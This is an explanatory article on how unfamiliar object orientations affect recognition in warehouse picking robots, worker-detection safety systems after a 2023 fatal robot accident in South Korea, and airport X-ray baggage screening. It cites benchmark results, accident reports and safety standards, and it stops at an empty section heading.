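Suppose a robot has to move the tea from a tote to a tray. A camera above the tote takes a picture, and a program outlines each item, which is called segmentation. The program doesn't need to identify the items, but an unfamiliar orientation can still make it draw the outlines wrongly. If a box shows two faces in different colours, the program may take it for two items. The robot may lift two items together if one outline covers both, or grip an item badly and drop or damage it if the outline covers only part of it.

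The robot may then identify the item by comparing a camera image of it with stored photographs. An unseen orientation affects this step most directly. If the photographs show the front of the packet and the camera image shows the base, the two have few features that match.

Some robots also estimate how the item is lying. A two-fingered gripper has to close across a side narrow enough to fit between its fingers, and a robot that packs bottles upright has to detect which end is the top. A wrong estimate can cause a bad grip or placement even if the robot has recognized the item.

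A suction gripper needs less information. It presses a cup against the item and pumps out the air, so the program mainly has to find a smooth patch that is wide enough for the cup and close to the item's middle. A depth camera can show such a patch on any side of a box, including one the system has never seen. The grip can therefore hold despite many mistakes about what the item is or which way it faces. But a mesh bag leaks air, and a heavy bottle may need a slower movement than an empty one of the same shape. If the robot identifies the item before lifting it, it can look up the weight and what worked on earlier picks.

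Finally, cameras and scanners check the item in the air and on the tray. They have to confirm that the robot picked up only one item, that it is the right one and that it is intact.

### Amazon's record of 235,000 picks

The largest public record of such picks comes from an Amazon warehouse. *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 235,000 picks of over 190,000 products by a robot arm with a suction gripper. The arm emptied one tote after another, placing the items one at a time on moving trays, while a person corrected its mistakes. One camera photographed the tote from above, several photographed the item from the sides as it moved, and another photographed it on the tray. Most products appear only once or twice.

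Mitash and colleagues set three tasks for vision software: segmentation (outlining each item), identification, and detecting defects, meaning picks that went wrong. For segmentation, people outlined the items in about 50,000 pictures by hand. The researchers trained Mask R-CNN, a standard network for this task, on 70 percent of the pictures from the main group of totes. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted an outline as correct if it overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least half. The network scored 0.72 on new pictures of the same kind, 0.25 on pictures from a different warehouse and 0.11 on totes tightly packed with copies of one product.

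Those large drops aren't evidence about orientation, because the second warehouse had different backgrounds, goods and camera distance, and the packed totes had many identical edges side by side. Within the main group, the score also fell with crowding, from 0.95 for totes with up to five items to 0.38 for those with more than 26.

For identification, the software had to match pictures of the picked item with reference photographs of everything on the tote's list. Amazon had taken up to six reference photographs of each product during earlier handling. A network turned every picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and the program compared two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity:

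similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and 0 when they have nothing in common. The system identifies the item as the product whose reference photograph scores highest. As with the 3D-printed parts described above, the network can recognise a product it wasn't trained on if it has pictures of it.

The table gives the percentage of picks for which the program chose the right product. "Before" means it used only the overhead picture, and "after" means it also used the side views taken in the air. DINO is a predecessor of DINOv2. For the lower two rows, the team imitated new products by removing the reference photographs of the picked item for a fifth of the picks.

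| Network | Before | After | Right product in top three, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| DINO | 77.2 | 79.5 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-50, a fifth of items new | 57.7 | 58.0 | 70.7 |
| DINO, a fifth of items new | 61.9 | 63.6 | 74.8 |

The lower rows can be calculated almost exactly from the upper ones, since 80 percent of 79.5 is 63.6. The program identified items it had photographs of about as well as before, and it got every new item wrong because the right answer was not among its choices. A better matching network would not help unless the program could also answer "none of these".

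A milder version of the same problem occurs when a product has reference photographs but none shows the side facing the camera. Mitash and colleagues give examples in which the overhead picture shows an arrangement missing from the references and a picture of the item in the gripper helps. They don't count such cases, so the share of errors due to orientation is unknown. Adding side views of the item in the gripper raised DINO's score by only 2.3 points, and some of that gain may have come from lifting the item clear of its neighbours, not from showing its other sides. Other errors had nothing to do with orientation, as when a tote held two packs of coffee that differed only in flavour.

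These scores are not the error rates of Amazon's working robot. The team tested networks that had not been trained on the warehouse's pictures, and far stronger networks now exist. The working robot also had barcode scanners, which supplied the correct answers for the test.

### Naming an item and knowing how it lies

A robot can use a barcode to identify the tea packet, but not to work out which way the packet is facing. BOP, the public competition in pose estimation, has a task that tests this separately from identification. The program receives a picture and a list of the objects in it, and has to work out where each one is and how it is turned. The score is the percentage of estimates whose error is below a threshold, averaged over many thresholds and three measures of error. If an object is symmetrical, all three measures accept any orientation that looks identical.

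The table combines results that Nguyen and colleagues reported for the 2024 competition with the best later entries on BOP's public leaderboards for unseen and seen objects. "Unseen" means the program was not trained on the object. For these objects, the program received a 3D model and had five minutes on one graphics processor to prepare.

| Method | Objects | Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
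| GPose2023 (2023) | Seen | 85.6 | 2.7 |
| Flose (2026) | Seen | 86.5 | 1.8 |
| Co-op (2024) | Unseen | 75.9 | 0.8 |
| FreeZeV2.1 (2024) | Unseen | 82.1 | 24.9 |
| WAPR.v2.1 (2026) | Unseen | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| WAPR.v2 (2026) | Unseen | 84.5 | 50.8 |

The best score for unseen objects is now only 2 points below the best for seen ones. The most accurate method takes 51 seconds per image, too long for a robot that picks every few seconds, but a faster version takes less than a second and scores only 4 points lower. All six methods use depth as well as colour, and adding depth raised the score of one version of Co-op from 68.2 to 77.1.

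These objects are new to the program, but it can render their 3D models from every side, so their orientations need not be new. Nguyen and colleagues expect warehouses to have such models in most cases. Amazon's records for ARMBench, however, contained photographs, rough dimensions and weights but no 3D models. The BOP scores are probably too optimistic for a product known only from a few photographs.

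Finding the objects is still the weaker stage. Nguyen and colleagues call it the main bottleneck for unseen objects. *MR6D* (2025), which tested pose estimation for mobile robots on objects including pallets, likewise found that results depended on the quality of the outlines. *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose* (2025) describes a team in a 2025 bin-picking contest whose ordinary detector misnamed parts, missed small ones and reported some that weren't there. The paper attributes these errors to the parts' plain surfaces and the difficult lighting, not to their orientation.

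Vision-language models are the opposite, good at finding objects but poor at placing them in space. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them on 1,400 pictures with descriptions such as "the biggest mug". The models had to draw a flat box around the object and, separately, a 3D box with the right position, size and orientation. Gemini 4 Carbon did best on both, scoring 72.6 percent for flat boxes and 12.4 percent for 3D ones, even though the 3D scoring accepted looser fits. On one set of industrial parts, it scored 68.5 percent for flat boxes, while no model scored above 0.3 percent for 3D ones.

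Most of the 3D errors came from misjudged distance. The strongest models' predictions were in almost exactly the right direction, but their distances were off by 7 to 18 percent, enough for the predicted box to miss a small object. When Hodan and colleagues supplied the true distance, Gemini's 3D score rose to 58.7 percent and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 3.0 to 60.1 percent. The remaining errors came from size and orientation. In a warehouse, a depth camera could supply the distance.

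The DORI test measures only how well models judge orientation. In *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026) used it to ask 24 models 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 images, 63 percent of which were computer-generated. Boxes mark the objects in question, so the models don't have to search for them. Broad questions ask, for example, whether a car faces the camera, and exact ones ask for an angle. The best scores were 54.2 percent on broad questions and 45.0 percent on exact ones, compared with 25.7 and 16.5 percent for guessing. Many open models scored close to guessing. Even RoboPoint, a model built for robots, scored only 31.1 and 15.3 percent.

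The questions closest to warehouse work are about whether an object is in its usual pose and how to turn it back if it isn't. On the broad version of these questions, the six commercial models scored between 5 and 22 percent, below the 34.8 percent expected from guessing. Scores this low suggest that the models tend to pick one particular wrong answer, so they may reflect how the models handle the question as well as what they can see. In an easier version of DORI with three choices per question, 14 experts were roughly 20 points more accurate than the best commercial model.

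Tasnim and colleagues also trained a small open model on 27,000 of the questions, and its scores on 7,000 others rose by 37 to 43 points. Some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the format, but it suggests that the models' usual training causes much of the problem. The newest models in the study, GPT-5-mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, are at least a generation old, so the best current scores may be higher.

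Even a model trained to report orientation can depend on the picture being upright. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a model, OG-VLM, in *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding*. In ordinary single photographs, it came within 15 degrees of the reference orientation for 30 to 32 percent of objects. Turning the pictures by 90 degrees reduced that to 0.05 percent, and turning them upside down reduced it to 16.7 percent. After the 90-degree turn, the model's estimate of the upward direction was off by 84 degrees on average, so it was answering almost as if the picture were still upright. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a reliance on upright scenes, and suggest training on rotated pictures or telling the model the direction of gravity.

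When a camera looks straight down into a tote, "up" points out of the image towards the lens, and the top edge of the image is the far side of the tote. A model that takes the top edge for up would probably misjudge orientation in these pictures too, though OG-VLM's test did not include any. The test measured only orientation, so it doesn't show that OG-VLM would have misnamed the objects.

### Looking again, scanning, weighing and refusing

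A robot that is unsure can take another picture from a different place. BOP has a leaderboard for industrial parts. R6D (2025), the workshop that hosts the competition, describes these parts as hard because they hide one another, reflect light and are often symmetrical. On this leaderboard, the method FRTPose-WAPR.v2 scored 71.4 with one view and 83.4 with several. Most of the gain came from one of the three collections, where its score rose from 60.8 to 92.6, and on another it didn't change. The best entry overall, at 88.1, used several colour views and took about 30 seconds per image. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from seeing new sides of a part and how much from seeing past an obstacle.

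A barcode scanner can identify an item without relying on its appearance, but it needs a clear view of the barcode. Scanners on several sides make this more likely, though the gripper or a fold in the packaging may still cover the code. In Amazon's system, when no scanner had read the code, a person scanned the item by hand after it left the robot's work area.

An item's weight doesn't depend on its orientation. Amazon's records list each product's weight, so a scale could show that the robot had lifted two packets of tea instead of one, but it could not distinguish two flavours of the same coffee.

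If these checks aren't available or don't agree, the robot can refuse to name the item and call a person. To decide when, Mitash and colleagues compare the program's two best guesses. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the confidences in the first and second choices, the measure is

confidence in the match = 1 − *c*₂ / *c*₁

A match can be scored by dividing the second-highest confidence by the highest and subtracting the result from 1. Confidences of 0.60 and 0.15 give a score of 0.75, while 0.40 and 0.38 give 0.05. A warehouse could accept the match that scores 0.75 and send the one that scores 0.05 to a person. The measure can fail on a new product that resembles one item on the list much more than the others, because the wrong match then gets a high score.

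A worked example shows why a warehouse needs several of these checks. Assume, for easy arithmetic, that a robot makes 600 picks an hour. At DINO's 79.5 percent accuracy, it would misname 123 items an hour. At 99 percent it would misname 6 an hour, and at 99.9 percent about 5 in an eight-hour shift. If a fifth of the items were new and the program never declined to name an item, it would give 218 wrong names an hour, even with 79.5 percent accuracy on familiar items. Of those, 120 would be for new items.

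If scanners read the barcodes of 95 percent of the items, 30 an hour would be left unread. Picture matching with 79.5 percent accuracy would get about 6 of those wrong, and perhaps more, because an item whose position hides its barcode may also be hard to recognise. A person scanning all 30 by hand at ten seconds each would need five minutes of every hour. Under these assumptions, unfamiliar orientations would mostly add a little labour.

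### Lost items, torn packages and a can of bear repellent

The errors of picking robots mostly cost money, apart from injuries such as the 2023 death at a South Korean packing plant. If the system records the wrong name for an item, the warehouse loses track of it. Mitash and colleagues give this as the reason a program should name an item only when it is very likely to be right. The direct cause of such a loss is a recognition error, but the unfamiliar view behind the error could come from a new orientation, new packaging or a product with no photographs.

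Damage to goods is less closely related to recognition. ARMBench includes 4,070 videos of picks that damaged a package. The package opened in 2,951 and the item came apart in 2,165, so both happened in at least 1,046. ARMBench records what went wrong but not why, and a weak seal can tear in a robot's grip even if the robot has identified the package correctly. Robots also picked up several items at once, which Mitash and colleagues often saw in totes that were crowded, held several copies of one product, or mixed large and small items.

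Detecting the damage is a separate recognition task that depends on the camera angle. A torn flap may face away from the camera, and one item can hide another. In single pictures, the team's baseline network caught 73 percent of damaged packages but only 34 percent of multiple picks, and it raised false alarms on 5 percent of good picks. The team says warehouses usually require more than 95 percent caught and less than 1 percent false alarms. Combining views from several cameras would probably help, since a defect hidden from one may be visible to another.

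The false alarms matter because most picks go well. Suppose 6 of the 600 picks an hour went wrong. The network caught 57 percent of the two kinds of defect together, so it would catch 3 or 4 of the 6. It would also raise about 30 false alarms, so a person checking every alarm would find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten. A system that met the required standard would raise about 6 false alarms and seldom miss a real defect.

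The consequences can be worse when the package holds something dangerous. In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. News reports at the time described an accident, not a recognition error. A suction robot that hasn't identified what it is holding can't handle an aerosol can more gently than a tin of beans. But the warehouse has a list of what is in each tote and could use it to keep such products away from the robot, whatever their orientation.

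## The death at a South Korean packing plant in 2023

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot that stacked boxes of bell peppers killed a man at a packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. The first news reports said it had mistaken him for a box. Two days later the police gave a different explanation, which did not involve the robot misidentifying anything.

### Two accounts from the same police

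The man was in his forties and worked for a robotics company. According to The Business Standard's *Robot crushes man to death by mistaking him for food box*, the plant had postponed a test run from 6 November to 8 November because of a problem with the robot's sensor. At about 7:45 p.m. on 7 November, he was checking the sensor when the robot's arm gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries.

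The first account came from the Korean news agency Yonhap, which cited the police. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* relayed Yonhap's account that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* also reported that police believed the sensor had registered him as a box and the gripper had then lifted him.

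*An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, an Associated Press story by Kim, gives the second account. Kang Jin-gi, who led investigations at the Goseong police station, told the agency that the robot was a machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence. Another police official, who would not give his name, said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. He said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The police thought human error was more likely than a fault in the machine, but they were still looking for technical defects.

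The second account deserves more weight because it came later and drew on the video. But its main source was anonymous, and the investigation was only two days old. No final finding appears to be public. Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* reports that prosecutors found too little evidence to charge the company's chief executive over a 2022 death at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek, which is probably another death that Kim mentions. That decision concerned criminal liability and isn't evidence of what happened in Goseong.

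The AI Incident Database's *Incident 599* still gives the first account of the death, in which a robot failed to tell a man from boxes of produce, although the evidence no longer supports it. The entry relies on two British newspaper articles, and an automatic classifier has labelled the cause as AI and the problem as "lack of capability or robustness". A count of recognition failures based on the database would therefore include this death, even though the police said the machine had no AI.

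### A sensor that detects only boxes

None of these reports names the type of sensor. Many simple packing machines use a beam of light across the conveyor. When something blocks the beam, the controller moves the robot's arm to a fixed place, closes the gripper and lifts. Engineers may call this a box detector because boxes are what usually block the beam, but a person's arm or head would also block it.

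If the Goseong machine worked like this and the man's box set it off, its sensor correctly detected a box. If his body set it off, the signal was a false alarm, but better training pictures could not have prevented it, because such a sensor does not learn from pictures. Neither account includes an unusual posture or a box turned an unusual way, so the death is not evidence that unfamiliar orientations cause accidents.

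The death shows that detecting the right object is not enough to make a movement safe. The controller also needs a signal when someone is within reach of the arm. A warehouse robot that correctly identifies every packet of tea and completes every step of the pick can still crush a hand resting beside a packet.

Several other robot accidents happened while people were checking or repairing equipment, but the accounts don't describe a robot mistaking a person for an object. In Alabama in 2016, a 20-year-old machine operator and three co-workers entered a robot's enclosure to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Hyundai, Kia parts maker, Joon LLC failed to protect workers from crushing* (2023), inspectors cited the company for 51 safety violations.

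A Korean case report, *재해사례연구 기계분야*, describes a 2002 death in the same province as Goseong. A robot that moved parts between presses had stopped, and a worker went in to check whether a sensor was working. The robot restarted and drove his head into the upper die of a press. The report lists four causes: he was inspecting a machine in operation, nobody had cut the main power, he had no helmet, and he was inexperienced. In Japan, the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's list of fatal accidents, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, includes an agency worker who leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment in June 2025. The robot trapped him, and he died the following January.

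National figures also suggest that maintenance is especially dangerous. *중대재해처벌법에 대한 이해②* (이, 2021), an article on South Korea's law on serious accidents, counts 201 deaths in manufacturing between 2018 and 2020 in which machinery caught or trapped someone. Of those deaths, 132 (66 percent) happened during maintenance or repair. These figures cover all machinery. For industrial robots alone, Asia Business Daily reports 355 casualties from 2011 to 2020, including 29 deaths. The robot caught or pinched the person in 187 cases and struck them in 121.

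### Fences, light curtains and padlocks

A fence usually protects people near an industrial robot, with a gate interlocked so that opening it stops the robot. Where goods have to pass in and out, a light curtain can replace part of the fence. It is a row of parallel light beams, and the robot stops when anything interrupts one of them. A laser scanner protects an area of floor in a similar way. It sweeps a beam around, times the reflections to measure distances, and stops the robot if anything is inside a boundary that an engineer has set.

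A simple box detector and a light curtain can both work by sensing a blocked beam, but the detector starts the robot arm and the light curtain stops it. The light curtain stops the robot for anything that blocks the beam, so it doesn't have to recognize a person or account for which way they are facing or what they are wearing. Some production time is lost when there is a false alarm.

Engineers also have to place the sensor far enough from the robot. The minimum distance is

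*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

where *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, *T* is the total time the sensor and robot need to bring the arm to a stop, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it responds. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a stopping time of half a second and 1.1 metres for an outstretched arm above a scanner near the floor, *S* is 0.8 + 1.1 = 1.9 metres.

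A person's posture can still affect whether these devices detect them. A laser scanner that sweeps 30 centimetres above the floor may pass over someone lying flat, and a light curtain with a gap beneath it may let someone crawl through. But an engineer can find such gaps with a tape measure and close them by lowering the beam. Testers can check a scanner with a dark cylinder about as thick as a leg, without needing thousands of pictures of people.

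Safety-rated sensors and their circuits also monitor themselves, so a broken wire or a failed lamp stops the robot instead of leaving it unguarded. For robots, a common target is fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

Sensors at the boundary protect people outside it, but a technician who has to work inside needs lockout. This means switching off the main power, padlocking the switch in the off position and keeping the key until the work is done, so that nobody can restart the machine by accident. The Korean report on the 2002 death recommends lockout first, followed by a fence, an interlocked gate and experienced staff. A recent prosecution in Australia also centred on isolating the machine. The Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor in Queensland reports that a food packaging company pleaded guilty after a robot arm reactivated in January 2025, knocked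 a worker over and broke three of their ribs.

A technician can't test whether a sensor triggers a robot while the robot's power is locked out. For such tests, industrial robots have a slow manual mode, usually limited to 250 millimetres a second. The arm moves only while the technician holds a switch half pressed, and stops if the technician lets go or clenches it in panic. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary of the current robot standard, the mode selector should lock in each position, for example with a key, so that nobody can switch the robot back to automatic by mistake. The news reports don't say which mode the Goseong robot was in, or whether it had a fence.

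### When a camera has to detect the worker

Fences suit robots that stay in one place. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues contrast these traditional robots with newer ones that work alongside people in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*. A laser scanner on a mobile robot can protect people nearby, but it also stops the robot for a dropped carton or a badly parked pallet. A camera system that identifies people could let the robot slow down for a worker and continue past a carton.

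This makes safety depend on recognition, and the design determines what happens when the software makes a mistake. If the robot stops only when the software detects a person, a crouching worker it misses is in danger. If the robot keeps moving only when the software identifies everything nearby as harmless, the same unfamiliar posture will usually cause an unnecessary stop. The second design can still fail if the software labels a curled-up worker as a sack, and its extra stops lose some of the production time the camera was meant to save.

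A third option is to keep the scanner and use the camera only to slow the robot earlier. If the camera misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot.

The accident reports and rules discussed here don't show how often a camera would miss a worker who is crouching, lying down or half hidden. The nearest evidence is indirect. Abbas and Deny tested networks on turned objects, but those networks were naming things, not detecting people. The robot mowers that didn't stop for a crawling child may have relied on contact sensors. In a US military test, Marines reportedly got past a camera system by somersaulting, though they were trying to fool it.

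People working around machines may be hard to detect. They crouch, kneel and reach under equipment, so three angles are not enough to describe how a body appears to a camera. The equipment may also hide all of a technician except a back and a helmet. People take these postures during maintenance, when many of the deaths occur. But a detector doesn't have to identify who someone is or what they are doing, so one visible arm may be enough.

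Suppose, as an invented example, that people enter a robot's area ten times an hour, that one entry in ten involves crouching, and that the camera system misses 1 percent of crouching people. It would then miss someone once every 100 hours on average. A limit of one dangerous failure per million hours is 10,000 times stricter. The comparison is rough, because the limit mainly concerns equipment faults and a miss injures someone only if the robot then moves into them, but a 99 percent detection rate would still fall far short of what a safety engineer would accept.

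Someone who kneels at a machine for a minute looks nearly the same in every picture, so a system that misses the person in the first picture may well miss them in all the others. Taking more pictures therefore helps less than it would if the errors were independent. In that case, a system with a 1 percent chance of missing a person in each picture would miss them ten times in a row with a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. A second camera on the other side of the machine would probably add more protection than a faster one in the same place.

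A useful test would vary only the workers' posture and report the misses for each posture, along with the longest run of consecutive missed pictures.

### The robot standard and the European rules

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, changed in 2025. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* calls this the first major revision since 2011. The new text spells out requirements for functional safety (the reliability of the sensors and controls that keep a machine safe) that the old one often only implied. It also includes requirements for robots that work with people, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The second part of the standard covers complete robot installations. ISO (2025) lists commissioning and maintenance within its scope, so it applies to the kind of work the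 man in Goseong was doing.

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. (Some older guides give 14 January, but a correction to the law changed the date, as a table from the consultancy IBF Solutions shows.) The regulation's preamble cites a finding that existing product safety law had gaps in covering new technologies such as artificial intelligence. The new definition of a safety component expressly includes software, so a program that detects people and stops a robot can count as a safety component.

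Manufacturers may assess the safety of most machines themselves. The regulation requires an outside body to check certain products, including safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning. Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the regulation doesn't define this term technically. It could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or also those that learn before sale and then stay fixed. Intertek says most systems in use are of the second kind. A network trained on photographs to detect people would normally be one of these, so whether an outside body has to test it may depend on which meaning applies.

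Under a further law, in force since 27 July 2026, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that can affect a machine's safety. It adds that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

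In Northern Ireland, where the machinery rules also apply, the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) explains which AI systems count as high-risk. The AI must serve a safety function or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must already belong to a category for which the regulation requires outside assessment. The second condition holds even if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following an approved standard. It is uncertain whether a fixed network counts as "self-evolving". If it doesn't, and nothing else puts the product on the list of those categories, the high-risk requirements won't apply to it.

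Those requirements include risk management, control over the quality of training data, and reports of serious incidents. A regulator would most likely use the rules on data to ask whether a system has learned from pictures of people kneeling or lying down. The British government expects few machines to meet the conditions at present. A robot without AI, like the one the police described in Goseong, would not meet them, and the people who service it would still depend on the gate, the key and the padlock.

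## Airport baggage scanning: threats seen from any side

A person or program screening airport baggage has to recognise the rare gun or knife among objects that are almost all harmless. The weapon may lie at any angle, because people pack suitcases differently. A light curtain stops a robot when anything blocks its beams, but airports can't screen baggage that way because every bag is full of objects.

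### How X-rays make a picture

A photograph shows the near side of an object because it records light reflected from surfaces, whereas an X-ray image records the rays that pass through everything in the bag. *Automation of Detector Array Design for Baggage X-Ray Scanners* explains how a scanner builds this image. A tube sends a thin, fan-shaped beam through the bag, and a line of detectors on the other side measures what arrives. Each reading becomes one row of the image, and a conveyor belt moves the bag along between readings. These scanners can handle up to 1,500 bags an hour.

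The share of rays that gets through an object is

share = e^(−μ*t*)

where *t* is the thickness the ray crosses and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs rays. Metals have a high μ and clothing a low one. If a ray crosses several objects, their values of μ*t* add up. The order makes no difference, so the picture doesn't show which object is in front, and a hairdryer above a laptop merges with it into one dark shape.

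Most scanners measure X-rays at two energies, and software uses the two measurements to estimate the material. *Automatic threat recognition of prohibited items at aviation checkpoints with x-ray imaging* (Liang, Heilmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a colour scheme in which organic materials appear orange, ceramics green and metals blue. Areas that no X-rays get through appear black, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

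An object's X-ray image changes as the object turns. Suppose a steel ruler is 30 millimetres wide and 1 millimetre thick, and each millimetre of steel lets through three quarters of the X-rays that reach it. If the ruler lies flat to the beam, it appears as a pale strip 30 millimetres wide. If it stands on edge, it appears as a black line 1 millimetre wide, because the rays have to cross 30 millimetres of steel and only about 0.02 percent get through (0.75³⁰). The line stands out more than the strip, but it doesn't show the shape and markings that would identify the ruler.

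X-rays make orientation easier in one respect. Turning an object back to front shows a camera a new side, but X-rays pass through both the front and the back, so the X-ray image after such a half-turn is roughly a mirror image of the one before. The match is not exact because the beam fans out. A quarter-turn is still as disruptive as it is in a photograph, and the rest of the bag gives few clues about which way up anything is.

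### How viewing angle affects screeners

Long before neural networks reached checkpoints, the psychologist Adrian Schwaninger and his colleagues studied why human screeners miss threats. In *Increasing Efficiency in Airport Security Screening*, Schwaninger (2005) names three image properties that matter: the angle from which the item appears, how much other objects overlap it, and how complex the rest of the bag is. In a test he reports, 284 applicants for screening jobs saw 256 X-ray images for four seconds each and decided whether each bag was harmless. Half the images contained a gun or a knife, shapes that most people already know. All three properties affected performance, and applicants did substantially worse when the weapon was turned away from its easiest view. They also differed greatly in how well they handled these difficulties, and Zurich airport began using the test to select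 staff in 2004.

Bolfing, Halbherr and Schwaninger (2008), in *How Image Based Factors and Human Factors Contribute to Threat Detection Performance*, ran a larger test with 90 working screeners from two European airports. They used 64 prohibited items, each shown from the front and turned by 85 degrees. A program merged the X-ray image of an item with that of a harmless bag, so the team could set the angle and the overlap separately. They also varied the complexity and size of the bag. Two settings for each of the four factors gave 16 combinations per item and 1,024 images in all. The screeners also saw the same 1,024 bags without the items.

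A screener who rejected every bag would find every weapon, so the team scored performance with a measure that also counts false alarms:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A screener who catches 84 percent of the items and stops 16 percent of the harmless bags has a *d*′ of about 2. Catching 69 percent with the same false-alarm rate gives about 1.5, and guessing gives 0.

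The most important factor depends on the analysis. In the first analysis, view difficulty was the best predictor of whether screeners would find an item, accounting for 55 percent of the variation in *d*′ for guns and 58 percent for knives. But the team calculated view difficulty from how often screeners had missed the same item in the same view in other bags, so it also reflects how hard that gun or knife is to recognise from any side.

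The second analysis compared frontal views with turned ones, so it is the better guide to orientation alone. On an effect-size scale from 0 to 1, overlap scored 0.51, bag complexity 0.40, viewing angle 0.34 and bag size 0.04. A different choice of angles or amounts of overlap could change this ranking. Still, orientation clearly affected trained screeners' performance even when nothing else about the bag changed. The effect of orientation was weakest for home-made bombs. Bolfing and colleagues point out that these have several parts, each lying at its own angle, so no single turn hides all of them.

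Screeners who had spent more hours on training software did better, and the benefit was greater for turned items than for frontal ones. Training made much less difference to the effect of overlap. That seems plausible, because a person can learn what scissors look like end-on, but practice can't restore detail that the image has lost. However, the researchers did not assign the training hours, so the screeners who trained most may have been more able or motivated to begin with.

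The training software varies the views of each item, much as augmentation varies a network's training images. Schwaninger describes a library of 500 prohibited items, each in six basic views, turned by up to 85 degrees about one or both axes. A program mirrors every view and rotates each version in the image plane, which gives 72 pictures per item and 36,000 in total. The software then shows each trainee more of the views they find difficult.

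### Detectors for two US scanners

Schwaninger wrote in 2005 that recognising shapes in X-ray images was still very difficult for computers. By the late 2010s, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the country's airport checkpoints, was paying for software that could do it. In one TSA project, Duke University worked with the scanner manufacturer Rapiscan. *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting detector, which draws boxes around suspected items on the screener's display.

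The team first had to make its own training images. It filled suitcases, laptop bags and duffel bags with clothes, shoes and electronics, and usually added one prohibited item. The prohibited items were 62 firearms, 19 of them in pieces, 40 sharp objects, 10 blunt objects and 70 containers of liquid. The researchers varied the items' positions and orientations, and scanned each bag several times, flipping or rotating it between scans. The Rapiscan machine takes two pictures of every bag from nearly perpendicular directions. Packing, scanning and labelling took more than 400 hours and produced 13,786 images.

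They then trained four detectors that had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. The most accurate took 0.81 seconds per scan. The team recommended a slightly less accurate one, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-152 network, which took 0.25 seconds. It first proposes boxes that might contain an object, then labels the contents and adjusts the boxes' edges. The table gives its average precision.

| Item | Each view alone | Both views |
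|---|---|---|
| Sharp objects | 0.786 | 0.935 |
| Firearms | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Liquids | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| Blunt objects | 0.980 | 0.995 |

In both columns the detector processes each picture separately, and only the scoring differs. In the right-hand column, an item found in one picture counts as found in both, while every false alarm still counts. This corresponds to a checkpoint, where one correct box is enough to make a screener look.

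Sharp objects gained 15 points from the second view, while the other items gained at most 4. This is consistent with orientation causing many of the misses, since a blade is flat and a bottle is about as thick one way as the other. In one example, the detector missed a folding knife that had a very small profile in one picture and found it in the other. But a second view also helps when something covers the item in the first, so the 15 points combine the effects of orientation and overlap.

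The results don't show how the detector would handle an orientation missing from its training images. The team kept both pictures from each scan together when it split the images into training and test sets, but it didn't split them by orientation. The collection has about 87 images for each sharp object, so the same knife probably appeared in both sets at similar angles.

The earlier Duke project, with Smiths Detection, used a scanner that takes four pictures of each bag. A similar detector's average precision for sharp objects rose from 0.784 with separate views to 0.928 with all four. Liang and colleagues then tested this scanner more realistically by adding 15,000 scans of real passengers' bags to their scans of bags with weapons. They set the detector to raise false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary bags for firearms and 3 percent for sharp objects. Using four views instead of single views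 raised the share of firearms detected from 91.9 to 95.5 percent and the share of sharp objects from 89.8 to 94.0 percent.

The misses were not independent, as with repeated pictures of a kneeling worker. If they had been, a detector that missed a tenth of sharp objects in each view would have missed only 1 in 10,000 in all four, but in the test it missed 6 in 100. This is partly because four pictures give a detector four chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 3 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from objects that are hard to find from every side because they are small or the bag is crowded.

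### What missed items have in common

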